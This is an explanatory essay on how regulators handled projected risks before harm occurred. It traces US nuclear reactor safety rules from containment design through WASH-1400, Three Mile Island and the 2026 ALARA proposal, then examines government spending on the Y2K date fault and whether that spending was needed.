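As a substitute for distance, General Electric proposed in the early 1950s to enclose a prototype submarine reactor at West Milton, New York, in a steel sphere 225 feet across, which would hold in whatever the reactor released. The committee accepted the idea, and commercial plants later used airtight shells of steel or concrete. Like the NIH's later rules for weakened bacteria, this containment reduced the risk without anyone having to know how likely an accident was.

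A designer has to know how much pressure and heat a containment building must withstand, so the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) picked a "maximum credible accident", the worst one its reviewers found believable. For a water-cooled reactor, they usually chose a sudden break in the largest cooling pipe, after which the water would flash into steam and the fuel would melt. Reviewers assumed that if the building could contain that accident, it could contain any lesser one.

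The AEC used the same accident to decide where plants could go. Its draft siting rule, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), its successor as safety regulator, has since published, divided the surroundings into an exclusion area under the owner's control, an area that residents could leave in time, and nearby towns too large to evacuate. Under the final rule of 1962 and its companion guide, applicants assumed that melting fuel released all of its radioactive gases such as krypton and xenon, half of its iodine and 1% of its solids into the containment building. They assumed that the building leaked slowly, at the rate allowed in its design, and calculated the dose outside. A person who stood at the edge of the exclusion area for two hours could receive at most 25 rem to the whole body or 300 rem to the thyroid gland, where iodine collects. (A rem is a unit of dose adjusted for the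 damage that each type of radiation does. Americans receive about 0.3 rem a year from natural sources.)

The calculation implied more precision than the knowledge behind it supported. The AEC's own Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards objected, in comments that the NRC has also published, that nobody had reviewed the data critically enough to justify putting such numbers in a regulation. The final rule left open how much safety equipment could substitute for distance from populated areas, to be settled by operating experience.

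Calling an accident "credible" also relied on an unstated estimate of its probability. Reviewers who called the bursting of a reactor vessel incredible meant that it would almost never happen, but they had no failure records to support this. In 1962 Consolidated Edison applied to build a large reactor in Queens, just across the East River from Manhattan, which tested how close to a city center the AEC would allow a reactor. The company withdrew the application in 1964, before the AEC had to decide.

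### WASH-740 and the Price-Anderson Act

Companies were not confident enough in their reactors' safety to accept the full financial risk of an accident. Private insurers offered up to $60 million of cover per reactor, more than any other American industry could get, but the companies thought a serious accident might cost far more. General Electric told Congress in 1957 that it would stop work on the Dresden plant in Illinois unless the government set up an insurance scheme.

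To prepare the legislation, Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy asked the AEC how bad an accident could be. Scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory answered in March 1957 with a report, WASH-740. They imagined a reactor producing 500,000 kilowatts of heat about 30 miles from a city of a million people. In their worst case, the reactor lost its cooling water, the emergency cooling and the containment both failed, half of the radioactive material escaped, and the weather carried it where it would do the most harm. They calculated that such an accident would cause 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in property damage.

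The experts were much less willing to say how likely such an accident was. As Wellock (2021) recounts in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the AEC polled specialists and put the chance at around one in a million per reactor per year, but admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure. The same estimate of damage could therefore support banning reactors or dismissing the risk, depending on a probability that nobody could check. A worst case of 3,400 deaths averages one death per reactor every 300 years if the chance is one in a million, but more than three every year if it is one in a thousand.

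Congress used the Brookhaven study to help the industry. The study showed that an accident could cost far more than private insurers would cover, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in August 1957, adding $500 million of government cover to the $60 million from private insurers. The AEC had at first opposed any fixed limit because nobody had a reliable way to estimate the damage. According to Walker and Wellock, Senator Clinton Anderson chose $500 million rather arbitrarily, to avoid giving the industry a "blank check". The total of $560 million was 8% of the damage in Brookhaven's worst case, so the study did not determine the amount.

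The act also tightened safety procedures because of a dispute over the reactor near Detroit. The reactor was a fast breeder, a more complicated design that engineers had little experience with. In 1956 the AEC's safety advisers reported that they had too little information to be sure it could run at that site without endangering the public. The AEC still voted three to one to grant a conditional construction permit, and it refused to give Michigan's governor the report. Anderson's amendments gave the advisory committee a legal basis, made its reports public and required a hearing on every reactor application. In October 1966, a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant in the Detroit reactor and some of its fuel melted, but nobody was hurt.

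WASH-740 later became a burden to the AEC because opponents of nuclear power quoted its death toll without its odds. In 1964 the Joint Committee asked for an update, expecting better news, but the new reactors were larger and held more radioactive material, and the worst case rose to perhaps 45,000 deaths. The AEC then tried to estimate how likely such an accident was. One contractor used the short operating record to conclude that a major accident would happen no more than once in 500 years of reactor operation. Even as an upper limit, that allowed for two accidents a year among 1,000 reactors. A second estimate, partly based on judgement, put the chance between one in 100 million and one in 10 million billion. The AEC's staff considered both estimates useless, and the AEC did not release the update until 1973, when a lawyer for anti-nuclear groups threatened to sue.

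### When containment was no longer enough

In 1966 AEC advisers reviewing two large new plants, at Dresden and Indian Point, realised that a melted core might hold enough heat to burn through the reactor vessel and then break the containment building. People called this the "China syndrome", after a joke about where the molten fuel would end up. David Okrent, a member of the advisory committee, later described the discovery as a revolution in reactor safety. Before 1966, regulators had treated containment as a separate barrier that would hold even if everything inside it failed.

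Some advisers wanted stronger containment buildings. General Electric preferred to make the emergency cooling so reliable that the core would never melt, and the Atomic Energy Commission largely adopted this approach. It expanded its draft design rules from about two dozen to 70, many of them about backup equipment, and relaxed the requirement that containment survive a complete failure of the emergency cooling. An industry association saw no need to study extreme accidents because "a major meltdown would not be permitted to occur".

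Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, saw that this changed the argument for reactors. Advocates could no longer say that the worst accident would have no consequences. They had to argue that it was very unlikely, so they needed to estimate its probability.

Early estimates of reactor risk were disputed. Reactors have a shutdown system that inserts control rods to stop the nuclear reaction, and the AEC asked how often it might fail when needed. General Electric put the chance of an accident involving such a failure at less than one in 400 trillion, while AEC staff thought the system itself might fail once in every thousand uses. Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the AEC, called the company's figures "fake probabilities". In February 1983, the automatic shutdown failed twice within four days at the Salem plant in New Jersey, and operators had to stop the reactor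 by hand. The NRC issued a rule on such failures in 1984.

### How to calculate the odds of an accident that has never happened

Probabilistic risk assessment is a way to estimate the frequency of a rare accident from the failure rates of parts, which fail often enough for engineers to count. Suppose a reactor needs emergency cooling once in 100 years, and either of two pumps can supply it. Each pump fails to start once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together once in 10,000 attempts:

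0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

The reactor then loses its emergency cooling when it needs it once in a million years (0.01 × 0.0001 per year).

Now suppose that both pumps use the same electrical supply, which fails once in 1,000 attempts. The cooling fails if the supply fails or if both pumps do:

0.001 + 0.0001 ≈ 0.0011

The accident now happens about once in 90,000 years, eleven times as often as before, and a third pump on the same supply would hardly help. Engineers call the loss of several pumps to one shared fault a common-cause failure. Such failures are the main reason that estimates made by multiplying small probabilities come out too low.

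An analyst records such reasoning in a fault tree, a diagram that starts with a failure and works backwards through its possible causes. Bell Labs developed fault trees in 1962 for American missiles. An event tree works forwards, from an initial fault such as a broken pipe through the success or failure of each safeguard. A plant has thousands of parts, and the analyst must also estimate how often people make mistakes. The weakness is that the total leaves out any chain of events nobody thought of.

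In 1972 the AEC hired Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT, to apply this method to whole plants. Its leaders hoped the result would "bury" WASH-740, as one official put it. But one commissioner, James Ramey, said, "If it shows just one human life [lost], I'm against it." Ramey agreed to the full study in May 1973, after Rasmussen, who had not yet done much of the analysis, roughly estimated that a core-melt accident with serious health effects had a one-in-a-million chance of happening.

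The *Reactor Safety Study*, also called WASH-1400, cost several million dollars and employed nearly 60 experts. Its draft of August 1974 put the chance of a core melt at one in 17,000 per reactor per year, almost sixty times the figure that had reassured Ramey. With 100 reactors, that would mean one melted core about every 170 years. But the study found that most of these accidents would kill few people or none. It also found that small leaks, human error and common-cause failures contributed more to the risk than the huge pipe break on which regulators had concentrated. In March 1975, before the final version appeared, a candle that a worker was using to look for air leaks set fire to electrical cables at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, and the fire disabled many safety systems at once.

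Critics attacked the study's incomplete data and calculation errors. They also objected to its summary, which compared the risk from reactors with that from aircraft, meteorites and other dangers. Thousands of people had died in air crashes, so the risk of flying was known from records, while the reactor figures were largely calculated. In 1978 a panel under the physicist Harold Lewis reviewed the work for the NRC. It considered the method sound and urged the NRC to use it more, but concluded that the study had greatly understated its margin of error. The panel could not say whether the accident estimates were too high or too low. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its support for the summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk estimate reliable.

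### What did Three Mile Island confirm?

About ten weeks later, on 28 March 1979, pumps stopped supplying water to the steam generators of the second reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut itself down as intended. A relief valve opened to release pressure and then stuck open, but a light in the control room suggested that it had closed. Cooling water escaped through the valve for more than two hours. The operators misread their instruments as showing too much water in the system and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted.

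The accident at Three Mile Island began with a small leak and became serious through human error, two of the main dangers that Rasmussen's team had identified. It also disproved the industry's belief that a meltdown could not happen. American commercial reactors had operated for about 450 reactor-years by then. If the chance of a core melt was one in a million per reactor-year, the probability of seeing one in that time was about 0.05%. At Rasmussen's estimate of one in 17,000, it was about 2.6%. One accident is not enough to establish the true rate, but it is strong evidence against the one-in-a-million figure and suggests that even Rasmussen's was too low. Later accidents also suggest a higher rate. With Chernobyl in 1986 and three reactors at Fukushima in 2011, at least five power reactors have melted down in about 20,000 reactor-years worldwide, or one in 4,000, though these reactors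 varied greatly in design.

Some fears also proved exaggerated. The molten fuel did not burn through the steel reactor vessel, and the containment building held. Very little iodine escaped, far less than the AEC would have assumed in its siting calculations for a core in that state. People living within 50 miles received an average of about 0.001 rem. The accident supported Rasmussen's finding that melted cores would be more common than experts had thought and usually less deadly than WASH-740 had implied.

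However, the study's analysts paid too little attention to the risk that operators would misunderstand the situation and turn off working equipment. They mostly asked how often people would fail to do what they should. An early article on reactor safety, now in the NRC's archive, had warned that any system "can be defeated by a great enough fool". But the operators at Three Mile Island were trained people using a misleading control panel, a problem that is more common than foolishness and that regulators can do more about.

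### Was this really regulation before harm?

Several reactors had gone wrong before 1979, though no large commercial plant had suffered a core melt.

| Accident | What happened | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Chalk River, Canada, 1952 | Operating mistakes and jammed shut-off rods let the power surge in a research reactor and wreck its core; nobody died | Canadian designers separated emergency shutdown from the ordinary controls |
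| Windscale, England, October 1957 | A fire in a military reactor without a containment building spread radioactive iodine; officials stopped sales of milk from about 200 square miles | Britain passed a licensing law in 1959 and set up a nuclear inspectorate |
| SL-1, Idaho, January 1961 | A worker pulled the central control rod too far out of a small army reactor; the explosion killed all three men present | American reviewers required that no single control rod be able to start a reactor |
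| Browns Ferry, Alabama, 1975 | A cable fire disabled safety equipment at a commercial plant; the cores were unharmed | The NRC issued detailed fire rules in 1980 |
| Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, 1979 | Half of a commercial reactor's core melted | The NRC required better operator training, control rooms and emergency plans |

The basic system of rules came before nearly all of these accidents. The committee published its distance formula two years before Chalk River, and Congress required licences in 1954. WASH-740 appeared seven months before the Windscale fire, which later studies estimated may have caused a hundred or more cancers. The AEC began work on the siting rule in 1959 and published a draft in February 1961, a month after the SL-1 accident. Neither Windscale nor SL-1 had prompted the rule, but officials knew about both when they finished it.

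Many of the more specific rules followed accidents. Officials had foreseen the general danger and built several layers of protection against it, but they were much worse at predicting which part would fail. For example, no one had listed accidents involving a candle or a misleading light as credible. *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry* argues that the 1979 accident changed the focus of federal legislation and brought increasingly strict standards over the next six years. The early rules still mattered at Three Mile Island. Engineers had imagined a meltdown a quarter of a century earlier, so the plant had a containment building, which kept the radioactive material in.

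### Did projected risks lead to too much regulation?

In 1969 Chauncey Starr, the dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, complained that experts' excessive caution was producing "nuclear hypochondriacs". He compared the risks and benefits of many technologies and calculated that nuclear power was safer than almost any other. Supporters of nuclear power still make a version of this argument. American plants completed in the 1980s cost several times as much, after inflation, as those completed in the early 1970s, and companies cancelled more than 100 orders. Many of those companies burned coal instead, and coal smoke kills people every year. If rules against an improbable accident caused that choice, they may have led to more deaths than they prevented.

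It is hard to say how much of the expense came from regulation, because interest rates were also high, demand for electricity grew more slowly than companies had expected, and some companies managed construction badly. Companies had begun cancelling reactors by the mid-1970s, before Three Mile Island. Some of the most disruptive rule changes were responses to the Browns Ferry fire and Three Mile Island, so critics can't blame them on projections of harm alone.

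The historical record suggests regulators were too strict about some things and too lax about others. They required plants to withstand an enormous pipe break but paid little attention to small leaks. *Book review*, a LessWrong essay on Wellock's book *Safe Enough?*, describes nuclear regulation as full of mistakes but gradually improving, mostly because people became better at measuring risk. This is a reasonable reading of the *Reactor Safety Study*. Its sponsors wanted a public relations tool, but they learned from it that they had been worrying about the wrong accidents.

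### The dispute over low doses

The current argument about over-regulation concerns small doses of radiation. Regulators use the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that the extra risk of cancer is proportional to the dose, however small the dose is. A common estimate is five additional cancer deaths for every 10,000 people who each receive 1 rem. At that rate, the total dose from Three Mile Island, about 2,000 rem spread over 2 million people, would eventually cause about one death. About 400,000 of those people would die of cancer anyway, so nobody could detect the additional one.

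Researchers have good evidence of harm at high doses, but at low doses they must detect a tiny effect against this large background. With the same estimate, a study would need about 100,000 exposed people and as many unexposed ones to have a good chance of detecting the deaths caused by a dose of 10 rem per person. At 1 rem it would need about 10 million in each group, because detecting a tenth of the effect takes a hundred times as many people. The linear model at low doses is therefore a projection, and officials may never have incident data to replace it.

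For about fifty years, American rules have also required plants, hospitals and laboratories to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", a principle called ALARA. It applies even to doses below the legal limit, which is 5 rem a year for workers. If every dose carries some risk, it makes sense to avoid doses that are cheap to avoid. In 2015 three petitioners asked the NRC to abandon both the model and the principle, arguing partly that low doses are good for people. The NRC refused in 2021 because it saw no convincing evidence for that claim.

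In May 2025, President Trump issued an executive order meant to speed up reactor construction. As Zhang (2026) reports in *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards*, the order said that the model and ALARA "lack sound scientific basis" and told the NRC to reconsider both. It also criticized the requirement that plants guard against radiation below natural levels. Later that year, the Department of Energy removed ALARA from its own rules without asking for public comment.

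In its July 2026 proposal, the NRC accepts only half of the order's argument. It keeps the linear model as the best available because scientists have not agreed on a threshold below which radiation is harmless. It cites a 2020 analysis that concluded any such threshold would be no higher than 1 rem, a fifth of the annual limit for workers. Two large studies of radiation workers support a linear relationship for some cancers even at low doses, according to the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA*.

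The NRC would nevertheless drop the requirement to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), arguing that people have come to read it as "as low as possible" and that inspectors and companies have no clear point at which to stop. Under the proposal, employers would have to train workers who might receive more than 0.1 rem a year and monitor those who might receive more than 0.5 rem, with further precautions as doses approached the limit. The ordinary limits for workers and the public would stay the same, though the NRC could allow higher public doses in particular cases. An employer could decline a further precaution by showing that it cost too much, and the NRC suggests $5,200 for each rem avoided per person as a reasonable cut-off. This cut-off makes sense only if low doses carry a risk. At five deaths per 10,000 rem, it equals about $10 million per life saved, close to what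 other American agencies use.

Critics say the change has no scientific basis. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* points out that the NRC confirmed the science behind ALARA in the same document that would abolish the rule. Pappas (2026), in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*, warns that people near nuclear sites could receive higher doses. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, replied that the agency was only removing ambiguity and did not expect major changes at existing large plants, according to McDermott (2026) in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*.

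The NRC has a fair point about clarity, since a duty to do whatever is "reasonable" is hard to enforce consistently. But the burden looks small by its own figures. It expects the change to save the industry about $9.5 million a year and regulators about $1 million, though it says some benefits, such as faster innovation, are hard to measure. By the NRC's cut-off, an extra 2,000 rem a year in total across all affected workers and members of the public would cancel the measured savings. Whether doses would rise that much depends on how many employers would keep their current practices once the law no longer required them.

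The NRC published the proposal on 15 July 2026 and took comments until 31 August, according to the National Law Review (2026). In late July the agency expected to finish the rule within months. It does not appear to have issued a final version by early December, so ALARA remains a legal requirement for the plants, hospitals and laboratories that the NRC regulates.

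## Why did governments pay to fix the Y2K computer fault, and was the money needed?

Governments paid to repair their computers because engineers could show them the fault. A technician could set a computer's clock to a few minutes before midnight on 31 December 1999 and watch what happened, whereas nobody could safely test the effects of a reactor meltdown near a city. The clock tests showed that many programs would fail, but not whether the failures would spread through power, banking and transport. Fear of that wider breakdown was behind much of the spending. It did not happen, and people still disagree about whether the repairs prevented it.

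### Two digits for the year

In the 1960s programmers often kept data on 80-column punched cards, and computer storage was expensive, so they left out the "19" and stored 1965 as 65. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017), a lecture by a software engineer who had led Y2K consulting at Deloitte & Touche, quotes Alan Greenspan, who wrote such programs before running the US central bank. Greenspan told Congress in 1998 that it had never occurred to him that the programs would last more than a few years.

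A program works out someone's age by subtracting the year of birth from the current year. For a person born in 1965, the sums are:

In 1999: 99 − 65 = 34

In 2000: 00 − 65 = −65

A person born in 1965 turns 35 in 2000, but a program that stores only the last two digits of the year subtracts 65 from 0 and gets -65. The negative age might make the program stop, or the program might drop the minus sign, treat the person as 65 and start paying a pension. In January 2000, payroll software at the German Opera in Berlin treated a child born in 1995 as 95 years old, so the parents lost a family subsidy. Comparing dates goes wrong in the same way. For example, a bank card that expires in "00" seems to have expired a century ago.

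Engineers could repair a program by storing all four digits of the year, but then they had to change every file and every other system that exchanged dates with it. In a cheaper repair, called windowing, they changed the program to read 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019, and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. The calculation then becomes 2000 − 1965 = 35. Windowing fails when dates pass the end of the window, or when two linked systems use different windows. Many organisations bought new systems instead.

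### What was certain and what was projected?

The evidence for the Y2K fault was more direct than any that officials had in the ozone, DNA and reactor debates. Everyone knew the date of the danger, and programmers could read the cause in the code and demonstrate the failure in advance. In mid-1997 Chrysler closed its car plant at Sterling Heights, Michigan, and turned the clocks there to 31 December 1999. The security system would not let anyone in or out, and the time clocks used to calculate wages stopped working. A year later, a Swedish utility ran the same test on the computers in a nuclear reactor, which did not recognise the new date and shut the reactor down.

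Programs that handled future dates had also been failing for years, so there were incident data before 2000, although the harms were small. Thomas repeats a story that the British retailer Marks & Spencer rejected a delivery of tinned meat in the late 1980s because its computer read an expiry date in 2000 as 1900. In 1992 a school in Winona, in the United States, invited Mary Bandar, aged 104, to join a class of four-year-olds because a computer had calculated her age as 92 − 88 = 4. Later in the decade Visa found that a tenth of its card machines could not handle cards expiring after 1999, and asked banks to stop issuing such cards temporarily.

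Many individual programs were therefore certain to fail unless somebody repaired them. The claim that these failures would spread was a projection. They could spread because banks need electricity and telephones, power companies need telephones, and one computer can pass false dates to another. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005) cites a forecast of severe economic damage that the economist Edward Yardeni gave the US Senate in 1997. According to the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which the United Nations sponsored and the World Bank funded, experts still had not agreed at the end of 1999 on how likely large power failures were or how long any would last.

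Much of the alarm concerned embedded systems, the small computers built into lifts, pumps and factory machines. By one estimate there were about 7 billion of them in 1996. The National Research Council's *Strategic Management of Information and Communication Technology* (2007), a study of the US Air Force's Y2K work, explains why any one chip was unlikely to cause a disaster. For that to happen, the chip had to rely on a built-in date, the date had to contain the error, the chip's job had to depend on the century, and its failure had to disrupt something important. A lawn sprinkler, for example, may need to know the day of the week but not the century.

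Suppose one chip in ten passed each of these four steps. One in 10,000 would then cause serious trouble, or 700,000 out of 7 billion chips. Nobody knew the real proportions. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found that 10% used dates and that 4% of those had a date fault, which is about three controllers, or 0.4% of the total. A British government report found that around 15% of embedded systems in factories failed date-handling tests. The two results are hard to compare because a machine can fail such a test by printing the wrong year and still do its job.

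### What moved American officials?

The American government was slow to address the fault. A 1968 federal standard specified two-digit years, and the government did not recommend four-digit years until 1988. In 1995, three people were working on the problem at the Air Force-wide level. One of them told National Research Council researchers that they felt like "vacuum cleaner salesmen" when they tried to interest their superiors.

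Auditors and members of Congress did much to change this. A House subcommittee under Representative Stephen Horn held the first hearing in April 1996 and began to give agencies letter grades. In February 1997 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, put Y2K on its list of high-risk federal problems. GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000) explains that it did so to get agencies to examine their exposure and plan repairs.

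From May 1997 the White House budget office required the large agencies to report every quarter. The first reports showed that only 21% of their mission-critical systems, the ones they could not do their work without, were ready for 2000. Later that year the office found too little evidence of progress at four of the 24 largest departments and agencies, had concerns about twelve, and judged that the other eight appeared to be on course. Congress held more than 100 hearings in four years, and the auditors produced over 160 reports and statements. The Department of Energy admitted that Horn's grades had got the attention of its senior managers.

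The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, supported the auditors. It called the problem "very serious" and wanted the top leadership to take charge of it. In February 1998 President Clinton set up the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, chaired by John Koskinen. Koskinen oversaw the agencies' work and pressed states, companies and foreign governments to do their own. The council formed more than 25 working groups for industries such as electricity and telecommunications.

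Companies were afraid to tell each other what they had found about the Y2K fault. Customers might sue a manufacturer that wrongly declared a product safe, and competitors worried that sharing information might break antitrust law. In October 1998 Congress passed the Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act, which gave limited legal protection to companies that shared such information. Leaders of the electricity industry then held regional meetings to tell small local companies about faulty chips and how to test them. That October Congress also provided $2.25 billion for repairs at civilian agencies and $1.1 billion for the Pentagon. By December 1999 the budget office reported that 99.9% of mission-critical federal systems were ready.

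Officials needed less proof to justify Y2K repairs than agencies had needed to ban CFC sprays, because most of the repairs were to the government's own computer systems. The budget office also thought Y2K was simpler than other computer problems because it was finite and had a fixed deadline.

Fear of blame then led the Air Force to do far more work than the evidence justified. Its computer managers were used to occasional failures and wanted to concentrate on important systems, but their superiors often would not accept any risk. Staff felt that an undefined policy of "due diligence" required them to investigate any fault that anyone could imagine. One unit spent months on an inventory that included checking whether a Toyota Land Cruiser would work in 2000. Auditors added to the pressure, and one officer summed up their position as "If it's got power, check it." Refrigerators received similar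 attention to payroll and supply databases, although there was excellent evidence for repairing the databases and almost none for inspecting the refrigerators.

### Britain's campaign

British officials faced the same ignorance among senior managers. In a survey of 535 organisations in May 1995, 70% of computer managers were fully aware of the problem, but only 15% of senior managers were. Of the organisations surveyed, 8% had done a full audit. In June 1996 the deputy prime minister wrote to every government department to ask how prepared it was. The government helped to set up Taskforce 2000 to warn companies, and the Labour government elected in 1997 added a better-funded agency, Action 2000, whose budget grew from £1 million to £17 million. The 1998 budget set aside a further £70 million to help small and medium-sized businesses gain the skills to find and fix the fault.

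Accountants had at least as much influence over large companies as these campaigns did. By 1997 most audit firms had warned their clients that they would need assurance about essential systems before they could approve the accounts. Directors who had ignored their computer staff had to take this warning seriously. Suppliers took advantage of it, and some refused to certify equipment they knew had never contained a clock, so that customers would buy replacements. Thomas, who defends the Y2K effort as a whole, reports this.

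### What did the repairs cost?

Estimates of the worldwide cost differ by hundreds of billions of dollars. Thomas gives a range of $300 billion to $500 billion but warns that the evidence for it is poor, while the International Y2K Cooperation Center put private spending at $200 billion. *Computer experts try to explain why Y2K bug's bite wasn't worse*, a press report, put American spending at more than $100 billion. The Pentagon spent about $2.5 billion of this, including $1.16 billion by the Air Force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Midnight Crossing*. Australia's official estimate was A$12 billion. Quiggin, an Australian economist, suspects this was too high, because the federal government was more thorough than most and spent only A$544 million on its own programme.

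These totals include some money that organisations would have spent anyway, for example to replace old computers. Besides protecting against date errors, the money paid for many organisations' first full list of the systems they owned. A 2006 study cited by the National Research Council found that companies that had invested heavily in computing before 2000 were better placed to do business online afterwards.

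### What went wrong in January 2000?

On 27 January 2000, a director at the General Accounting Office (GAO) gave Congress a list of Y2K failures. Most of the cases below come from that testimony, *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (Willemssen 2000). The figure for Medicare claims comes from the GAO's later report.

| System | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| A US military intelligence satellite system | The ground station could not process its data | The Pentagon used backup procedures; full service returned on 3 January |
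| Wind-shear alarms at eight US airport sites | The alarms showed an error and stopped | Staff restarted them; the longest gap was 2 hours 12 minutes |
| Medicare, the US health programme for older people | A bank could not receive payment instructions electronically | At least $50 million reached hospitals and nursing homes a day late |
| Medicare claims | Doctors and hospitals sent bills dated 1900 or 2099 | Contractors had received at least 50,475 of them by mid-February |
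| Card payments | More than 7,000 small merchants had not upgraded their software | Over 470,000 duplicate charges, nearly all corrected by 26 January |
| Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago | A telephone system could not pass on tax payments | $700,000 arrived a day late, out of about $5 billion that day |
| A power station in Kazakhstan | The owners could not afford to replace faulty systems | Staff worked the controls by hand, with 250 devices for each power unit |

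Willemssen reported no failure that stopped American power, telephone, water or banking companies from providing services. Thomas lists fifteen reactor shutdowns in Spain, Ukraine, Japan and the United States, but does not give their causes. Some of the trouble came from the repairs. According to Thomas, a faulty Y2K fix caused a satellite failure, and a last-minute fix delayed flights along the American east coast.

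The most serious known harm came to light later, in England. A computer program used in nine hospitals began to miscalculate the ages of pregnant women in January 2000. The risk of Down's syndrome is calculated partly from the mother's age, so more than 150 women received wrong results. Some women at high risk were told they needed no further tests. The error was discovered only when a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies with the condition.

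### Did countries and firms that spent little suffer for it?

The best way to test the value of the repairs is to look at places that made few of them. Quiggin did this and concluded that most of the money was wasted. He would have repaired the critical systems that had to run continuously and fixed nearly everything else only when a fault appeared, an approach called "fix on failure". He had argued this in the Australian press in September 1999, before the outcome was known.

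Italy is his main example. Its official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and months before the deadline its head estimated that only one in five Italians thought the problem was serious. In November, Britain's Taskforce 2000 advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year. The Australian Treasury doubted some of these warnings at the time and was puzzled that Germany and Japan had been rated high risks, according to The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour*. Italy then had little more than minor errors, such as courthouse computers that got prisoners' dates wrong by a century.

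But Italy had done more than its reputation suggested. It spent about $2.5 billion in 1999, or $97 per telephone line, while the United States spent $195 per line. The International Y2K Cooperation Center calculated spending this way because it used telephones as a rough measure of how many computers a country had. Italy also got more for its money by starting late. In 1996, repairing business software cost $1 to $2 per line of code, but automated tools later cut this to a few cents. Repairing an accounting program of 500,000 lines would have cost $750,000 at $1.50 a line and $15,000 at 3 cents.

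Late starters benefited in other ways too. When a manufacturer corrected a product for its American customers, Italian customers could use the same correction. Engineers elsewhere had already tested power stations and telephone exchanges and found that serious faults occurred in only a few situations, so late starters didn't have to repeat the whole search. Motorola, with a Y2K budget of $225 million, helped its suppliers in Asia and paid for support staff for paging and radio networks in Italy over the new year.

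Quiggin responds by asking why Australia did not wait and copy other countries, if that was possible. Countries that depended most on computers had more to lose by waiting, and somebody had to pay for the first tools, but his question is fair for a medium-sized country whose suppliers were mostly American.

Spending differed much more elsewhere. The same index ran from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria, a roughly 160-fold gap that cheaper tools alone are unlikely to explain. Bulgarians' lower dependence on computers explains some of it. Quiggin recalls in *Y2K*, an essay written 25 years after the event, that governments warned travellers away from Russia too. He argued in an earlier paper that eastern Europe had almost entirely ignored the problem, yet no national breakdown followed there either.

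But information from these countries was limited. Koskinen acknowledged on 2 January that American embassies could not check with private companies abroad as officials did at home, and that they mostly reported whether services such as power and telephones were working. The lack of reported trouble in Russia is therefore good evidence that the worst fear, long national blackouts, did not come true there, but it tells us little about errors in Russian payrolls or hospitals.

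Quiggin's strongest evidence comes from small businesses. The United States had more than 23 million of them, surveys had found many unprepared, and few reported trouble in January. The President's Council replied that companies rarely report faults they fix quickly. Before the new year, more than 70% of surveyed companies said they had already had Y2K faults, almost none of which the public had heard about. This explains the lack of reports, but it also supports Quiggin, because it means many firms fixed faults as they appeared without much harm.

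The duplicate card charges are evidence for both sides of the argument. The software supplier said it had told merchants in February 1999 that they would have to upgrade, and the 7,000 who had not done so had failures, so the risk to unrepaired systems was real. But the card companies spotted the duplicates within days and reversed nearly all of them before the end of the month.

Fix on failure works only if someone notices the failure. The English hospital program kept running and gave believable answers, so nobody knew it needed fixing. It probably fell outside Quiggin's exception for critical systems, since his example was an aircraft's navigation system, which has to respond continuously. A better exception would have covered any system whose errors could go unnoticed and injure people.

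Quiggin also argued that the failures seen in 1999 could be used to predict those in 2000. Many organisations began their 2000 financial year during 1999, and the consultancy Gartner had predicted that 35% of all Y2K failures would occur in 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Nobody had reported a failure of a critical system in 1999, so his best estimate for 2000 was that there would be none.

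That conclusion is a little too strong. If such failures happen independently, there is a 5% chance of seeing none when three are expected, and Gartner's ratio would then imply five or six in 2000. But five or six failures would be far from a general collapse, so the quiet year was a sound reason to doubt the worst forecasts. It was weaker evidence that repairs could stop, because many of the systems that got through 1999 safely had already been repaired.

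Thomas accepts that some people exaggerated the threat, including suppliers who wanted sales and religious groups who expected the end of the world. But Thomas thinks "a huge number" of repairs, along with looser connections between systems than people had feared, explain why there was little disruption. The National Research Council also concluded that enough faults had occurred to show that the problem was real and the repairs important, though its interviews are some of the best evidence of waste. Nextgov's *Lessons learned* (2000) reported similar disagreement. Bruce McConnell, who directed the international center, said, "We did it right," while one critic called the federal effort "a total breakdown" of proper method.

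The evidence supports repairing large systems that paid people, moved money or protected people's safety, because tests had shown that such systems would fail and some failures would have been hard to spot. It does not support inspecting every electrical device. Nobody knows how much was spent on each, so Quiggin's claim that most of the money was wasted may be right but is unproven.

Quiggin explains the waste by the incentives officials faced, which did not depend on the exact share wasted. An official who recommended waiting would get little credit for saving money and a lot of blame if anything broke, while one who recommended checking everything could say afterwards that the checks had worked. The Air Force officers who told the National Research Council about "due diligence" described being under the same pressure.

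### How can anyone tell prevention from a false alarm?

A quiet January was what both sides had predicted. Suppose someone thought in 1999 that there was a 50% chance that unrepaired computers would cause a disaster, and a 95% chance that the repairs would prevent it. The chance of a quiet January was then 95% if the danger was real and 100% if it was not. By the ordinary rule for updating probabilities, the chance that the danger had been real becomes:

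(0.5 × 0.95) ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.49

The quiet has hardly changed the estimate. In a country that made no repairs, the same person might have expected only a 10% chance of a quiet January if the danger was real. The figure then falls to about 9%:

(0.5 × 0.10) ÷ (0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.09

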